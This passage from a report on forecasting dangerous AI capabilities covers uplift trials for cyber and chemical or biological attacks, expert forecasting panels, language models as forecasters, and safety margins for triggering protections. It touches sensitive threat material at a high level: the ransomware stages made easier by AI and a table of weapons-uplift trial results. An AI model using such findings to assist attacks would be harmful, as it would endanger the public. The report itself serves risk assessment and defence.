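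SaferAI also treats the main figures in its models as independent of one another and assumes that defences stay the same. A critic who commented on the summary argued that this leaves out the most important effects, because more people will attempt attacks if they become more profitable, and companies will spend more on defence if losses rise. He would rather give experts a full description of a new model and ask them directly how much damage it will cause. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who give a single total may be imagining different attacks. It conceded that combining the narrow answers might lose any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions, and hopes to compare the two approaches.

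The critic's objection is serious for a forecast of total damage, but the division into stages is more useful for deciding what to test. In the ransomware scenario, criminals without AI found it harder to gain extra privileges on a computer than to move from one computer to the next. With the AI models of 2025, moving between computers became the harder step. Developers who want early warning of more serious attacks would therefore do well to track their models' ability to move through a network.

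*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biosecurity experts have few past attacks on which to base their estimates, while cyber experts can draw on decades of records of software flaws and break-ins. It recommends including people who know biological weapons, people who work on defences against them, and people who can interpret test results. Their estimates still need checking, because biosecurity experts greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the 2025 laboratory trial.

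### Uplift trials

An uplift trial replaces an expert's guess about a stage with a measurement. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, then compare the results. They don't let participants choose because those who choose AI may already be more skilled or determined. If 20 of 100 people succeed with AI and 10 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of two.

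*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding a condition in which the AI system works alone. If the system in the example succeeds 2% of the time on its own, most of the gain comes from people and AI working together, and the number of people willing to do harm limits the danger. If it succeeds 19% of the time, the people add almost nothing, and one attacker could run thousands of copies.

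A trial shows what people manage to do with a model's answers, which a test score does not. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that different evaluations represent different attackers. Results from students can't show what specialists would gain from the same model, or vice versa.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift trials on chemical, biological and similar weapons. These are some of the results.

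| Trial | Participants | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Teams playing attackers, 2024 | 15 teams | No significant effect |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | No significant effect |
| Anthropic, laboratory work, 2025 | 8 people | No evidence of an effect |
| Trial of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Not given | 2.53 times as good with Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
| Computer-based tasks, 2026 | 57 novices | 4.16 times as accurate |

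These results don't establish a trend, because the trials used different people, tasks and measures of success as well as different models. The largest effect comes from work on a computer, and the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear effect. Repeating the same trial with each new generation of models would track the danger much more directly than loss or time horizon does, but nobody has published such a series.

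Results from uplift trials can be out of date by the time they appear. When the results of the 2025 laboratory trial came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon about six times as long as that of o3, one of the models the participants had used. A trial of existing models also can't show what future ones will do. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason to use expert estimates as well, since experts can consider a model that nobody has built. Researchers also can't run some trials, such as one that would recruit elite state hackers to attack real ministries.

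Keeping AI away from the comparison group is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI-written answers and that participants may use AI tools at home. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, but 30% of the comparison group secretly use it. That group will succeed 13% of the time, and the measured effect will be a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2.

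The developer may also change the model during the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers test a single version throughout. It also proposes lowering the accepted risk of a false positive from the usual 5% to 0.5% for new claims. To keep the same chance of detecting a real effect, a trial would then need about 70% more participants, and most trials are already too small.

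*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, concludes by contrast that formal significance tests make little sense for these trials, because regulators don't yet need a single yes-or-no answer. It recommends that researchers instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. This is good advice for a small trial, which may reveal the step at which beginners get stuck even if it can't measure the overall effect. But a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold needs a yes-or-no answer, and a description of what eight people did will rarely provide one.

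### What expert panels expected

A panel of experts can give a forecast when nobody has run a trial. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, as experts and superforecasters did on three earlier benchmarks.

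The programming result is less striking than it looks because the test had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the report. That means GPT-5.2 solved five, while the experts had expected it to solve about two. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from 12% to 62%.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

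The experts' forecast implies a doubling every seven months, which is close to METR's trend since 2019 and much slower than its trend since 2024. Their longer forecast was slower still, with the median expert expecting an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Going from 1.5 to eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, so even at METR's slowest doubling time of 196 days, the horizon would reach eight hours in August 2027. Naam's estimates of about six and nine hours for leading models in November 2026 are not METR measurements, but they suggest a simple extrapolation would have been more accurate than the panel.

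A forecaster can therefore use a panel's median as a check, but should hesitate to let it override a recent trend. Panels may be more useful for questions that have no trend, such as how a test result relates to harm. However, it takes longest to find out whether a panel was right about those questions.

### AI systems as forecasters

Since experts are slow and expensive, developers and researchers may turn to language models for forecasts, as SaferAI did for eight of its scenarios. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models make worse forecasts when a series grows faster and faster and may then suddenly stop growing or fall.

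One experiment used 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until the authorities intervened. It gave language models unlabelled numbers from the early growth phase and asked for a range of later values. Models with higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index made worse forecasts, with a correlation of −0.62 between index score and accuracy. When the series grew in a straight line before a similar fall, higher-scoring models made better forecasts, with a correlation of +0.61, so the fall alone does not explain why they did worse on the epidemics.

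The more capable models detected the exponential growth and extended it further. Their forecast ranges still included low outcomes, but the top of the range rose with the curve. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on COVID-19, measles, American house prices and hyperinflation. For Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6's response included the possibility that a currency reform could end the inflation, but its central forecast still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the problem for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

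Common ways of scoring forecasts miss this failure. Suppose two models forecast a series that now stands at 40. Both give a 90% chance that it will be higher in a year, but one gives a 10% chance that it will exceed 200 and the other a 10% chance that it will exceed 2,000. A year later, the series stands at 50. The models score equally well on whether the series would rise. A score that also covers the top of the range penalizes each model by a tenth of the amount by which its upper figure exceeded the outcome, which is 15 points for the first and 195 for the second.

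Merrill and colleagues did not ask models to forecast AI progress, but time horizons have grown in the way that caused the errors, and nobody knows whether that growth will continue. If it does, the more capable models' high forecasts would be right. But it would be risky to treat a language model's forecast as independent confirmation of an extrapolation from METR's trend, because the model may simply be extrapolating the same trend.

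### Acting before the threshold

A developer can act without a date if it starts to install protections while its models are still well below the threshold. The distance below is the safety margin. As an illustration, suppose the threshold is a time horizon and the developer measures the margin in doublings:

margin = (test interval + time to install protections) / doubling time + measurement error

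The fraction allows for progress between tests and during installation. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger the day after a test, and nobody notices until the next one. The last term allows for models that are more capable than the test indicates.

If a developer tests every three months and needs six months to install protections, the time horizon doubles every four months, and the measurement could be off by one doubling, the safety margin is 9/4 + 1, or 3.25 doublings. Since 2^3.25 is about 9.5, the developer has to begin installing protections when the measured horizon is about one-tenth of the dangerous threshold. For a threshold of 100 hours, the trigger would be about 10.5 hours. If the doubling time were three months, the margin would be four doublings and the trigger would be one-sixteenth of the threshold, or about six hours.

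| Doubling time | Time to install protections | Margin in doublings | Trigger as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 months | 2.1 | about 1/4 |
| 4.7 months | 6 months | 2.9 | about 1/8 |
| 4 months | 6 months | 3.25 | about 1/10 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 4 | 1/16 |
| 4 months | 1 month | 2 | 1/4 |

The growth rate comes from the curves, and it can change. When AISI cut its estimated doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7, a developer following this rule would have had to lower the trigger from about a quarter of the threshold to about an eighth.

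Loss curves and time-horizon trends don't show the time horizon at which a model becomes dangerous, and an error in that threshold can matter more than an error in the growth rate. If experts place the threshold somewhere between 40 and 400 hours, a cautious developer has to assume 40 and set the trigger for installing safeguards at about four hours. If the true threshold is 400 hours and the time horizon doubles every four months, the developer will start installing them 26 months before any model becomes dangerous. A better threat model or a larger uplift trial could therefore save more time than a more precise estimate of the growth rate.

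The rule also assumes that ability grows steadily, whereas it jumps when new models arrive. By one estimate, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was 2.86 doublings, although METR's measurements didn't confirm a jump that large. If a model just below the trigger were followed by one 2.86 doublings better, only 0.39 of a doubling would remain in the safety margin, or less than seven weeks at the assumed rate. Protections that take six months to install would not be ready in time. A developer can gain time by delaying the release, but the delay doesn't stop someone from stealing the model in the meantime.

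### Triggers and reports in practice

Developers have used similar rules without stating them as a formula. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. It also called for tests every three months, to catch improvements from further training and better tools. The policy aimed for a sixfold margin in effective computing power, so that training could continue while staff ran the tests. A trigger based on computing power is easy to apply because developers know roughly how much a training run will use before it begins. But a sixfold margin in computing power does not correspond to a fixed margin in dangerous ability.

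Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are closer to the rule, because the company has to estimate how far its models may improve before the next full assessment in order to set one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also asks developers to estimate when they will reach the next tier of risk. Developers can use the curves to estimate a range of dates if they can say where the tier begins.

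In 2026 Anthropic began to publish periodic risk reports, in which it weighs many kinds of evidence together. The blogger thezvi (2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*) was sceptical of them at first, but now welcomes them because Anthropic discloses a lot that it did not have to. The August report and its accompanying documents run to 186 pages. Such a report can include evidence that no single score covers, such as what staff say about working with a new model. It is less useful as an alarm, because outsiders can't tell in advance which result would lead the company to act. It also depends on the company's own judgement, which METR had already questioned in its review of the February report.

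### The cost of starting early

The main objection to wide margins is that protections are expensive and would often begin too early. In the four-month example, the developer starts 13 months before it expects to reach the threshold. If a test catches the model at once and measures it correctly, the protections are ready seven months before anyone needs them. Meanwhile, security rules may slow the developer's own researchers, and filters may turn away customers with harmless requests. Competitors who wait avoid these problems. If the threshold is also too low, the protections could be in place years before anyone needs them, and staff may stop taking the next warning seriously.

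Developers can reduce these costs by setting a separate safety margin for each measure. More frequent testing is cheap and can begin at one-sixteenth of the threshold. Engineers can design and rehearse the expensive protections early without switching them on. If this preparation cuts installation time from six months to one, the trigger for installing them rises from one-tenth of the threshold to one-quarter. At four months per doubling, the developer can wait another five months.

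A developer can often tighten a filter on a model's answers within days, so it can wait for stronger evidence before doing so. Securing a company against theft by a foreign intelligence service takes much longer, and later improvements would not recover a stolen model. The case for a wide safety margin is therefore strongest for security against theft, even if some of the spending turns out to have been too early.
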